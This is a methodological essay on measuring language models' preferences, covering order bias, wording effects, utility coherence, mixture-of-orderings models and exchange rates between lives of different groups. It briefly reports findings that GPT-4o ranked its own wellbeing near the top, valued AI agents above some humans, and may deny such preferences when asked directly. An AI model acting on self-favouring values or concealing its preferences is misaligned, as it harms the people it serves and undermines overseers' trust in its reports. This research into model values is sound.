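With a two-year deadline, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the larger sum 50% of the time because it picked whichever option came first. Changing the labels from a and b to x and y made almost no difference, so a preference for the letter a did not explain its choices. Across the 30 models, the label format mattered little when the deadline matched one of the two payment dates, but it mattered more for several models when the deadline fell between one and five years.

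Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices were stable on one kind of question but depended on option order on another. With deadlines of one to five years, it always chose the sum that would arrive in time. With no deadline, it chose the larger sum 94% of the time when that option came second and 17% of the time when it came first, so its overall rate of 55% doesn't describe its behavior in either order. A menu for estimating w is more like the question without a deadline, because only the agent's preferences can settle the choice.

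### Indifference or no preference

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a model that always picks the option in the same position. One view is that the model is indifferent. On this view, always answering "A" is a reasonable way to break the tie when a forced choice allows no neutral answer, and averaging the two orders correctly gives 50%. Rios-Sialer and colleagues instead hold that a model whose choice reverses with the order has essentially no preference to measure, and that its average is an artefact of position.

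Instead of averaging, the researcher can treat position as part of the outcome, with its own utility. "Collude, listed first" and "collude, listed second" become separate outcomes, and the researcher estimates an exchange rate between position and payoffs. In the running example, a bonus of 3 for being listed first has the same utility as 6 units of the agent's own payoff, or offsets 30 units of loss to the outsider. This lets readers compare the size of the artefact with the concern for outsiders. However, the favoured position can change from question to question. The researcher could instead record whether an option is in the position favoured on that menu, but would first have to identify that position.

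Changing the payoffs can rule out indifference. An agent that is indifferent when the outsider loses 12 should prefer to collude when the outsider loses 8, so an agent that answers "A" at every size of loss isn't just breaking ties. Indifference also doesn't explain the choices of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. With deadlines of one to five years, it chose according to the order of the options whether the larger sum was $100,000 or $500,000. If it ignored the deadline, the amount should have affected its choice, and if it considered the deadline, it should always have chosen the smaller sum.

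An agent that fails the test may still have a preference that is smaller than its position bonus. At a temperature close to zero, the agent with true log-odds of 0.8 and a bonus of 3 always picks the first option. Its sampled answers don't reveal its preference on that menu, but its logit scores still give w = 0.2. If a model's scores are hidden, the researcher can raise the temperature or make the payoffs more lopsided until some answers change.

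### Layout and paraphrase

Correcting for option order does not remove the effect of wording. Buchanan and Foster re-estimated risk aversion for the seven public models using the same portfolios but two other prompts. One listed each portfolio's return and risk in a compact format, and the other replaced phrases such as "you have two options" with "you are comparing two". The estimates below are all corrected for order.

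| Model | Original prompt | Compact format | Neutral sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |

Llama 3.1 8B's estimated risk aversion falls by a factor of about 60 when the layout changes, even though no standard error in the estimates underlying the table exceeds 0.0004. The quality of the fit doesn't reveal this shift, since the equation explains 89% of the variation in Llama's scores under both prompts. The most risk-averse model also changes with the wording and format. It is Ministral under the original prompt, Gemma 2 under the compact format and Llama 3.1 8B under the neutral sentences.

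Some models are much steadier. Gemma 4's three estimates, for example, lie within about 13% of one another. The effect of wording therefore has to be measured for each model. There is no reason to expect w to be less sensitive to wording than these estimates are. Comparing two models' outsider weights under one wording means little unless the gap between them is larger than the shifts that rewording causes.

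### Variants that change the question

The changes so far (order, labels, layout and faithful paraphrase) should make no difference to someone who understands the menu. If the answers move, the movement is measurement error, and it makes sense to average the log-odds over the variants and report their spread. Other changes, such as telling the agent that it acts for a charity, multiplying the payoffs by a thousand, or replacing the outsider with a child, alter the choice itself and give the agent a reason to answer differently. Averaging over those variants would combine answers to different questions.

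Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, show how easily the two groups get mixed. They wrote 23 questions about general principles, made ten paraphrases of each, and recorded how often a model endorsed each principle. They then put the model in concrete situations, changing one factor at a time, such as the names, the probabilities or the model's role. On average, the rate at which the model followed a principle differed between the general and concrete questions by 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded. The gap was smallest, at 20 and 25 points respectively, for questions of equality and fairness, the category closest to w.

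Gu and colleagues conclude that a minor change in prompt format can often reverse a choice, but many of their changes go beyond format. In one pair of questions, the general version is whether people put looks above money when choosing a partner. For the concrete version, they tell the model that it is Peter and ask which of two women he likes. A model could consistently believe that most people care more about looks and still give Peter other tastes. In another pair, the general version is about sacrificing one life to save five, and the concrete version is about a car that would hit two people instead of five. A person could reasonably accept the first trade and hesitate over the second. The differences between general and concrete answers are evidence that the principles a model endorses are a poor guide to its concrete choices, but they don't measure how unstable the model is when the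 question stays the same.

The same problem arises in Rios-Sialer and colleagues' experiment, where eight descriptions cast the decision-maker as an individual, a head of household or a committee, among other changes. Some models' choices moved by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers count this as instability, along with sensitivity to order, although a committee may have good reason to be more patient than an individual. They also list reward size among the things that shouldn't change a stable answer. But GPT-5.4, with no deadline, took the larger sum 62.5% of the time when it was $100,000 and every time when it was $300,000 or more, as we would expect if it preferred more money.

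It is sometimes hard to tell whether a change in wording also changes an option's meaning. Renaming "collude" as "option B" may matter to an agent that objects to collusion as such. "The outsider loses 12" and "the outsider misses out on 12" may look like paraphrases, but many people regard harming someone as worse than failing to help. Adding that people "would otherwise die" to a question about lives saved can also change how the model interprets the option. Researchers should decide which changes count as irrelevant before collecting data, because afterwards it is tempting to classify a shift in w as a wording effect or a preference according to which result they wanted.

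Changing who the outsider is should count as a substantive change, because the recipient strongly affected considerate behaviour in Cassel and colleagues' experiments. A study of price-fixing could use both option orders and several paraphrases for each kind of victim, then report one w for customers and another for a rival firm. Each menu should go into a fresh session. Gu and colleagues warn that a model asked related questions in one chat tends to give answers consistent with its earlier ones, which would make its choices look more stable than they are.

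## What utility coherence shows and does not show

Estimating w assumes that one utility function describes the agent's choices. Researchers can test this assumption more broadly by asking a model about hundreds of unrelated outcomes and checking whether a single set of utilities reproduces its answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues ran such a test in *Utility Engineering* (2025) and concluded that language models have coherent value systems, and that coherence grows with capability.

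### How the test worked

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid that devastates the Earth. Each prompt showed two outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer. The model answered each question ten times with the outcomes in each order, at a temperature of 1. The researchers pooled the 20 answers, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent.

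The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the models compared only 8,965 of them, which an algorithm selected. It first paired each outcome with two others at random and fitted an initial set of utilities. It then repeatedly added 500 new pairs, favouring outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far, and refitted the utilities each time.

The final utility model is Thurstonian, with a separate mean and variance for each outcome. It has 1,000 parameters, or one for every nine pairs, so a close fit to the pairs used in estimation would prove little. In the version published at NeurIPS later in 2025, Mazeika and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on random pairs left out of the fit. A prediction is correct if the AI model more often chose the outcome with the higher mean utility. They also sampled sets of three outcomes and recorded how often the preferences formed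 a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x.

### The results in the two versions

The main results are correlations across models with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Measure | February 2025 version | Conference version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fit loss (cross-entropy) | −76.7% | – |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | – | 75.6% |
| Probability of a cycle | −78.7% | −78.7% |
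| Average confidence in a choice | 80.0% | 87.3% |

More capable models had fewer cycles and better fits in both versions. Both versions give the number of models as 23 in the text, but an appendix to the conference version lists 33. The models include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families. All date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them.

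The conference version adds a comparison with coin flips. Fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's held-out choices and 50.3% of the coin flips. Average confidence was 90.3% for GPT-4o and 58.7% for the coin. The coin's figure exceeds 50% only because 20 flips rarely split evenly. Both versions report a cycle rate below 1% for the largest models. But GPT-4o is one of the most capable models in the set, and the conference version reports its cycle rate as a logarithm that converts to about 2.5% if the base is 10, as it is in the plot.

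Part of the trend may reflect decisiveness rather than better-organised preferences. Suppose two models rank every outcome identically, but on a typical pair one picks its preferred outcome 60% of the time and the other 90%. A perfect fit would still have a cross-entropy of 0.67 for the first model and 0.33 for the second. With 20 answers per pair, the less-preferred outcome also wins a majority about 13% of the time for the first model, which creates spurious cycles, but almost never for the second. Mazeika and colleagues read rising confidence as a sign that preferences are becoming complete, but by their definition an indifferent agent also has complete preferences.

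### What a good fit supports

"Coherent" can mean that an AI model's choices rarely form cycles, that fitted utilities predict its new choices, that the sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful, or that the AI pursues a goal. A good fit is evidence for the first two. It is much weaker evidence that the gap sizes are meaningful, and almost no evidence that the AI pursues a goal.

A utility model will fit well whenever choices follow a fixed ranking, whatever that ranking is. An AI model that always picked the alphabetically first option would never produce a cycle, and its fitted utilities would predict nearly all of its held-out choices. The results count against the view that AI models answer at random, which is one of the views Mazeika and colleagues set out to refute, but they don't show that the ranking expresses values.

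Accuracy on random pairs is also a lenient standard because most of these pairs are far apart in utility, like the kayak and the asteroid. Estimating w, however, depends on choices between options the model values almost equally. Ajayi and colleagues used graded outcomes, a harder test that GPT-5.4 often failed even with reasoning on.

The choice of items can also raise the scores. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) applied the method to GPT-5.1. Experts developed 48 principles for AI in teaching, and Autenrieth wrote three scenarios for each: one that follows the principle, one that is neutral and one that contradicts it. GPT-5.1 compared all 10,296 pairs of these 144 scenarios ten times, five in each order. Of the sampled triples, 99.78% contained no cycle, and the fitted utilities matched the observed preference in 92.79% of pairs.

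To see how much of this comes from the design, we can compare GPT-5.1 with a hypothetical model that always prefers following a principle to neutrality and neutrality to contradiction, but chooses at random between scenarios of the same kind. Two-thirds of the pairs mix different kinds, so a ranking with three levels would predict 84% of this model's choices, and 97.3% of its triples would contain no cycle. GPT-5.1 exceeded both figures, so its choices contain a finer ordering, but it exceeded them by much less than it exceeded the figures for purely random choices (50% and 75%).

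#### The size of the gaps

The February version of *Utility Engineering* stated that coherent preferences determine utility up to positive affine transformations, which would fix the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. The conference version corrected this to monotonic transformations, which preserve only their order.

The difference affects the estimate of w. In the running example, suppose a researcher asks about each payoff separately and fits a utility of 2 for the agent gaining 4, 0 for no change and −1.2 for the outsider losing 12. If utilities add up and v = 0, colluding has a utility of 0.8 and w is 0.2. Doubling only the negative utility leaves the ranking of the three outcomes unchanged but lowers the utility of colluding to −0.4 and raises w to 0.4.

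Choice frequencies give some information about the gaps, but the estimates depend on the assumed shape of the noise, and lopsided choices give little information. Twenty identical answers are consistent, at the 5% level, with any choice probability above 86%, so if every σ is 1, the gap could be anything above 1.5. Menus that combine the payoffs, like the choice between colluding and competing, largely avoid this problem because the loss at which the agent switches gives w directly.

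Lotteries provide better evidence that the utility scale is meaningful. If the gaps between utilities are real, the utility of a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing should equal the average of the utilities of $100 and nothing. Arbitrarily stretching the scale would break that equality. Mazeika and colleagues found that deviations from it shrank as models became more capable, with a correlation of −87.4% between capability and error. The correlation was −67.6% when the models had to judge the probabilities of events themselves, such as the outcome of an election. These correlations show improvement across models, but the best model could still have a large error.

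#### Goals and roles

A set of A-or-B answers can't show whether the ranking guides anything else the model does. Mazeika and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple equations that predict an outcome's utility from the network's internal activations. The probes performed near chance on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and almost as well as the directly fitted utilities on larger models. The larger networks therefore contain information about utility, but a probe can't show whether they use it to choose. Finding that out requires evidence from the models' behaviour in other settings.

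Mazeika and colleagues also told a model to answer as various American politicians. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. The same network can produce very different rankings, so fitted utilities describe a model in a particular role. If a prompt can change a model's ranking, the ranking might also change without any instruction.

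### Several orderings in one model

Suppose a model ranks three options in the order A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. It then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Every individual ranking is consistent, but the majority choices form a cycle. Condorcet described this paradox for elections in 1785.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that something similar happens in language models. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. The models compared pairs of items, judging which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice (from the Moral Machine experiment), which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Every pair appeared in both orders and four wordings, with random labels.

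Before fitting a mixture, Chawla and colleagues tested whether any single ordering could explain the choices. If the noise has the same distribution for every item, and a model picks x over y and y over z at least half the time, it must pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices, a property called strong stochastic transitivity. They measured the average violation and compared it with simulated data from a single ordering, without assuming a particular shape for the noise. The violations were larger than noise could explain in nearly every combination of model and task, and they persisted when the wording and option order were held fixed.

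The researchers conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices under independent, identically distributed noise. That conclusion doesn't cover the model in *Utility Engineering*, which gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. x beats y 63% of the time and y beats z 92% of the time, but x beats z only 74% of the time. These rates violate strong stochastic transitivity even though the means give a single ordering. A true majority cycle would be stronger evidence against a single ordering, because with independent Gaussian noise the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues report such a cycle in the observed choices of GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

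#### The mixture model

Their alternative combines several Bradley–Terry models. For each comparison, the model draws ordering k with probability π_k. It then flips a coin with probability λ_k, which acts as a lapse rate, and otherwise chooses according to that ordering's scores θ:

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\lambda_k}{2} + (1-\lambda_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right].$$

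The fit includes coin flips because AI models often decline to choose in hard moral cases or say they are picking at random. It allows up to five orderings, with a prior that favours few. Chawla and colleagues summarise the result as an effective number of orderings, which is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight, 2 if two share it equally and about 1.4 if the split is 90 to 10.

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
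| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

An asterisk marks a fit whose estimation algorithm converged poorly. Values near 5 are best read as "several", because in tests on simulated data the method recovered up to four orderings well but recovered five less well.

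Extra orderings always improve the fit to the data used in estimation, so Chawla and colleagues also predicted choices on pairs they had left out. In most cases, the mixture matched or beat a single ordering, with or without coin flips. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. Yet the table shows several orderings for most models on those last two tasks, so some of the extra orderings apparently don't help with prediction. The comparison left out a Thurstonian model with separate variances, which might have closed some of the gap.

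Nine of the 28 fits produced essentially one ordering, including the one for Gemma 4 31B on the Moral Machine, even though the controlled test rejected a single ordering there too. A test with many answers can detect violations that are too small to justify a second ordering, or that have another cause. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several orderings from correlated noise around one. A mixture of orderings is itself a random-utility model with correlated random terms. When it draws an ordering that protects children, for example, the utilities of all options that spare children rise together.

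Different orderings don't necessarily reflect different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in its dominant one. Chawla and colleagues interpret such factual cases as persistent confusion about particular items. An agent that appears to give outsiders two different weights might likewise be misreading the outsider's loss some of the time.

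### What a mixture does to the outsider weight

An average w of 0.2 can describe an agent that always has w = 0.2, or one like the earlier agent whose reasoning omitted the outsider's loss half the time, with w = 0 in half its answers and w = 0.4 in the rest. With v = 0, β_own = 0.5 and a gain of 4 for the agent, the two collude at these rates:

| Outsider's loss | Always w = 0.2 | Half w = 0, half w = 0.4 |
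| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 83% | 82% |
| 12 | 69% | 64% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 12% | 44% |

The two agents choose almost alike on menus with losses of 4 and 20, and both are indifferent at a loss of 20, so either looks like an agent with w = 0.2. But when the outsider loses 40, the mixed agent is more than three times as likely to collude as the other. Someone who relied on the average would badly underestimate the risk of the most harmful deals.

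The indifference point equals the average weight here only because the two kinds of answer are equally common and equally noisy. If the agent had w = 0 in 70% of its answers and w = 0.67 in the rest, the average would still be 0.2, but the rate of collusion would never fall below 62%, so there would be no indifference point.

Repeating one menu doesn't reveal whether the agent draws a new weight for every answer, because even if it does, its answers to that menu look like flips of a single biased coin. The sign is again a rate of collusion that levels off at very large losses. When the rate levels off, it makes more sense to report the share of answers near w = 0 along with the average.

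When a model answers with a single token, the prompt fixes the logits, so the mixture can only describe the pattern of answers. Chawla and colleagues say only that models behave as if they had several orderings, and make no claim about mechanism. It is easier to imagine a model actually switching between orderings if it reasons before answering.

### Testing the fit formally

High accuracy doesn't establish that a Thurstonian model is correct, since a wrong model can still predict most choices. In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, Makur and Singh (2025) developed a formal test. Their null hypothesis is that the probability of choosing i over j is F(u_i − u_j) for some set of utilities u. The analyst picks the function F in advance, such as the normal or logistic curve.

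The size of a violation here is the distance between the true choice probabilities and the closest set that the model allows, which is roughly the typical error per pair. With n options and k answers to every pair, the smallest violation that any test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk), so quadrupling the number of answers per pair halves it.

A rejection would rule out only the chosen F with identically distributed noise, not every Thurstonian model. The test of strong stochastic transitivity doesn't specify the shape of the noise, but it also assumes that every item has the same noise. Neither test covers the version with a separate variance for each outcome. An analyst could test that version by checking whether majority cycles are more common than sampling error would produce.

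Studies of language models can also violate Makur and Singh's assumptions. Their theory requires the pairs to be fixed before any answers are collected, but in *Utility Engineering* earlier answers determined later pairs. Autenrieth met this condition by using every pair. The theory also requires choice probabilities to stay away from 0 and 1, but language models often give the same answer every time. A Thurstonian model treats "x or y" and "y or x" as the same question, so order bias alone can cause the model to be rejected if the analyst keeps the two orders separate.

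An agent can pass all of these tests and still have no single w. The tests allow each option any utility, whereas w requires utility to be a weighted sum of payoffs. An agent with a strict limit on outsiders' losses, for example, could rank the options consistently across all menus. To test for a constant w, a researcher can estimate the log-odds for each menu separately and check whether the three coefficients β_own, β_partner and β_out reproduce them. This requires more menus than coefficients, including some with losses on both sides of any suspected threshold.

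## Exchange rates between lives and groups

Mazeika and colleagues also used their fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates, such as ten American lives for one Japanese life. An exchange rate is the number of units of one good that have the same fitted utility as one unit of another. It depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities, not just their order.

### From utilities to exchange rates

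The outcomes in these experiments have the form "N units of X", where X might be lives saved in one country or years of healthy life for one person. The researchers first estimated a separate Thurstonian utility for each outcome, as in their main experiment. They then fitted a curve to the utilities of each good:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

The constant b is the utility of one unit, and the slope a measures how much utility rises with quantity. Because the curve is logarithmic, every doubling of the quantity adds the same amount of utility. With a slope of 0.4, going from 1 life to 2 adds 0.28, and so does going from 500 to 1,000.

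To find how much of good Y is worth N units of good X, set the two utilities equal and solve for the quantity of Y. Dividing that quantity by N gives the exchange rate:

$$R(N) = \exp\!\left(\frac{b_X-b_Y}{a_Y}\right) N^{\,a_X/a_Y-1}.$$

If the slopes are equal, the second factor is 1 and the rate is the same at every quantity. For example, if both slopes are 0.4 and the constants differ by 0.3, one unit of X is worth e^{0.75}, or about 2.1, units of Y.

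If the slopes differ, the exchange rate depends on the quantity. Suppose the gap is still 0.3 and the slope for Y is still 0.4, but the slope for X is now 0.3. One unit of X is still worth 2.1 units of Y, but 20 units of X are worth 20 of Y, and 1,000 units of X are worth only 376 of Y. Which group the model values more therefore depends on the number of people being compared.

The exchange rate also depends on the direction of the comparison. In the same example, one unit of Y is worth 0.37 units of X, which implies that one unit of X is worth 2.7 units of Y instead of 2.1. Mazeika and colleagues combine the forward and backward comparisons so that the rates are reciprocal and any good can serve as the reference. This makes the results easier to plot, but a single combined number doesn't show how the rate depends on quantity.

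Even with equal slopes, the meaning of the exchange rate is ambiguous. Suppose one agent counts each person from group X as 2.1 people from group Y, adds everyone up and takes 0.4 times the logarithm of the total. A second agent uses the same formula but counts everyone equally and adds a fixed bonus of 0.3 to any option that mentions group X. Both produce the same curves for single groups, so both have an exchange rate of 2.1, but they differ on mixed groups. If an option saves 100 people from Y, replacing one of them with a person from X adds 0.004 to the first agent's utility and 0.3 to the second's. Comparing outcomes that each name a single group therefore can't show whether a model gives each person from X more weight or just responds to the mention of X.

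### How small errors become large rates

The formula divides the gap between the constants by the slope and then exponentiates the result, so it can greatly magnify small errors. The table gives the exchange rate for three slopes when the true gap is 0.3 and the estimated gap is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5.

| Common slope | Estimated gap 0.1 | Estimated gap 0.3 | Estimated gap 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
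| 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 20 | 148 |
| 0.04 | 12 | 1,800 | 270,000 |

A low slope means that the fitted utility barely changes with the number of units. Closing even a small gap in utility then requires a huge quantity of the less valued good, so the exchange rate becomes very large. This could reflect an extreme preference, or it could mean that the model made little use of the number in the question.

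A figure in the February 2025 version, by Mazeika and colleagues, labels one exchange rate between individuals' wellbeing as 6.4 × 10²¹. The natural logarithm of that number is about 50, so if the two utility curves have the same slope, the gap between them must be 50 times that slope, such as a gap of 2 with a slope of 0.04. The utilities plotted for GPT-4o in this experiment run from about −2 to 2, and the quantities from about 0.1 to 10 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health). Over that hundredfold range, a curve with a slope of 0.04 rises by only 0.18. With the same gap, a slope of 0.05 would lower the rate to about 2 × 10¹⁷, and a slope of 0.03 would raise it to about 9 × 10²⁸. A nearly flat curve can therefore produce a rate this large from unremarkable utilities, although this arithmetic doesn't establish that one did so here. The conference version of the figure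 no longer contains the number.

Any rate above 100 in this experiment also requires extending a curve beyond the data. If the model has compared only amounts between 0.1 and 10 years, no two of them differ by more than a factor of 100.

Mazeika and colleagues guard against bad fits by dropping any good whose curve has a mean squared error above 0.05. This removes curves with widely scattered points, but not flat curves. An error of 0.05 corresponds to a typical miss of 0.22, which is more than the total rise of the curve with a slope of 0.04.

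Their robustness checks are also too coarse for this purpose. They re-estimated the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors and altered punctuation, with different phrasings and option labels, and after long, unrelated software-engineering text. The utilities correlated highly across these variations, and the correlations across temperatures exceeded 0.99. But if the utilities of 500 outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and a change of wording raises 10 of them, all about one country, by 0.3, the old and new sets still correlate at about 0.999. With a slope of 0.4, that country's exchange rate against every other country changes by a factor of 2.1.

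### The rates for GPT-4o

According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. From most to least valued, the countries in their plot are Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a similar experiment on religion, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Mazeika and colleagues add that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked directly.

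A third experiment concerned the wellbeing of particular people and AI systems. GPT-4o ranked itself second, behind the education activist Malala Yousafzai and just ahead of "a middle-class American". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a degree of selfishness. They also report that GPT-4o values other AI agents above some humans. In their plot, an AI agent developed by OpenAI ranks below the middle-class American but above Donald Trump, Elon Musk and Vladimir Putin. Trump and Musk swapped places between the two versions of the paper.

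The claim about selfishness depends on how GPT-4o interpreted "you", the word that stood for the model in these outcomes. In a critic's smaller version of the experiment, GPT-4o mini valued healthy years for "you" much more than for "you" with a note that this meant an AI assistant. It valued them even less for an AI assistant described in the third person. The model may therefore have answered partly as if "you" were a person. It is also unclear what a year of healthy life would mean for an AI system, so the comparison with a middle-class American may not have a definite meaning.

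### Newer models

An October 2025 blog analysis applied a similar method to models newer than GPT-4o. Its results have not been peer reviewed, and developers have since replaced most of the models. It reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving a white person from terminal illness one-eighth as much as saving a black person and one-eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. GPT-5 valued the lives of other racial groups almost equally, but white lives only about one-twentieth as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 showed a similar pattern. Grok 4 Fast was the only model with roughly equal rates across both race and sex.

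All the models preferred saving women to saving men, but the ratios were usually much smaller than those for race. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued a woman at about 1.5 men, while GPT-5 Mini valued a woman at 4.35 men.

The immigration results are the most extreme and give the clearest reason for doubt. Haiku 4.5 valued the life of an undocumented immigrant at about 7,000 times that of an agent of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. It ranked undocumented immigrants first among the categories and "illegal aliens", a separate category, second from last, although the two terms describe largely the same people. A model with a stable value for each life would not do this. The difference is easier to explain as a reaction to the tone of the description, like the fixed bonus of the second agent above.

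Models from several developers show similar patterns, so the GPT-4o results are probably not peculiar to that model. But a shared method can produce shared errors, and the blog analysis still relies on the original ambiguous question and the fragile conversion of curves into exchange rates.

### From an A-or-B answer to a willingness to trade

Critics responded soon after the February version appeared. One argued that the method doesn't support the claim that GPT-4o "is willing to trade off" American lives for Japanese ones. The experiment collected one-letter answers to hypothetical questions, and the ratio was calculated from two layers of equations fitted to those answers. It didn't test the behavior that people who hear the claim might expect, such as recommending the sacrifice of ten Americans to save one Japanese person when advising on a military conflict, multiplying the benefits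 of Japanese charities by ten, or accepting ten times as many workplace deaths at a company with American employees.

The paper's first author defended the study of hypothetical preferences by arguing that most of us would worry about a person who said they hated people from some country, even if we hadn't seen them hurt anyone. He also pointed out that the questions were about saving people from terminal illness, not about whether the model preferred one nationality to another, and that the logarithmic curves fit well.

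These replies justify measuring the answers, but they do not answer the critic's main point. A good fit to the utilities is evidence that the curve describes them, but separate evidence is needed to show whether the model would make such trades elsewhere. The experiment can support the claim that GPT-4o's answers imply a rate of ten to one under this question, but not the stronger claim that GPT-4o is willing to trade ten lives for one.

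A critic also objected to the estimation procedure. A rerun of the released code sometimes estimated a higher utility for receiving $600,000 than $800,000, even though a model asked directly would almost certainly choose the larger sum. Each such error also distorts the utilities of the outcomes the model compared with those amounts. The critic suggested estimating the curves directly from the choices, which would require fewer parameters and prevent these reversals.

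The first author answered that fitting free utilities first lets researchers check whether a logarithmic curve fits, instead of assuming it does. He recalled that the utilities from the selected pairs had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.97 with those from comparing every pair. That is accurate enough for a broad ranking, but if the utilities have a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of 0.95 leaves a typical discrepancy of about 0.3 for each outcome. Averaging over several quantities of the same good reduces the error in its curve only if the discrepancies are independent. It would make sense to fit the data both ways and report how much the exchange rates differ.

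### The reworded question

The original question describes the two outcomes as observations about the state of the world. For example, option A might be that 600 Christians are saved from terminal illness, and option B that 500 Muslims are. The question doesn't specify what happens to the other group. A model could treat the options as two pieces of news and choose the one it prefers, without assuming that anyone dies because of its choice.

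The critic who reran the code first suspected this when GPT-4o mini had a 68% probability of choosing to receive $30 over saving one Muslim from death. Its explanation cited the benefits of having $30 and the lack of detail about how the saved life would affect the world. With the options in the opposite order, the model chose to save the life 99.999% of the time.

The log-odds of choosing the life over the $30 are −0.75 in one order and 11.5 in the other. Averaging them to correct for order gives 5.4, a probability of 99.5%, so the result reflects extreme order bias more than a low value on life. Averaging the two probabilities, which is roughly what pooling answers from both orders does, gives 66% and makes the life and the $30 look fairly close in value. With the same prompt, the first author found that the model chose the life more than 95% of the time. When the critic tried again, the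 probabilities varied from one request to the next.

The critic then reworded the question so that each option also stated what would happen to the other group. Option A became that 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die, and option B became the reverse. In the $30 case, GPT-4o mini now chose the life more than 99.9% of the time in both orders. The full experiments on GPT-4o gave these exchange rates:

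| Value of one life | Original question | Reworded question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nigeria (Japan = 1) | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| United States (Japan = 1) | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim (atheist = 1) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christian (atheist = 1) | 0.17 | 0.73 |

With the original wording, the estimated exchange rates were 6.2 American lives per Japanese life and 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life. Rewording the question cut these rates to 1.7 and 1.4. The order of the groups stayed the same, so the rerun supports a preference in the same direction, but a much smaller one.

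Even with the original wording, the rerun gave rates of about 6, compared with about 10 in the paper. With a slope of 0.4, an error of only 0.2 in the gap would explain the difference. The first author reported that his repeated runs gave nearly identical rates, so the cause may be a difference in procedure rather than sampling noise.

It isn't clear why rewording had such a large effect. The rate depends on the gap divided by the slope, so it could have fallen because GPT-4o distinguished less between countries (a smaller gap) or because the numbers affected its answers more (a steeper slope). The second explanation is plausible because the reworded question gives each number twice. If the gap between Japan and the United States stayed at 0.73 while the slope rose from 0.4 to 1.4, the rate would fall from 6.2 to 1.7 without any change in how the model compared one American with one Japanese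 person. Reporting both slopes and gaps would show which changed.

A drawback of the rewording is that the text of each option now depends on the option it is paired with, whereas the Thurstonian model gives each outcome the same utility in all comparisons.

#### Different states of the world

The first author replied that the two questions describe different states of the world, so there was no reason to expect them to produce the same utilities. The original question was meant to measure how the model values an observation relative to some assumed background. In the conference version, Mazeika and colleagues list this background among their limitations. For instance, a model that already believes cancer has been cured may assign little utility to hearing that it has been. They report little distortion from this in practice.

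The critic answered that this reply undermines the original interpretation. Suppose the news is that somebody in Nigeria who would have died of malaria is saved. Malaria is common there, so the rescue is the surprising part. The same news about an American also implies that somebody caught malaria in the United States, which might signal an outbreak. Preferring the Nigerian news could then be reasonable and wouldn't mean that the model values American lives less. The first author objected that terminal illness exists everywhere, so the model learns very little from news that some people in a country have it.

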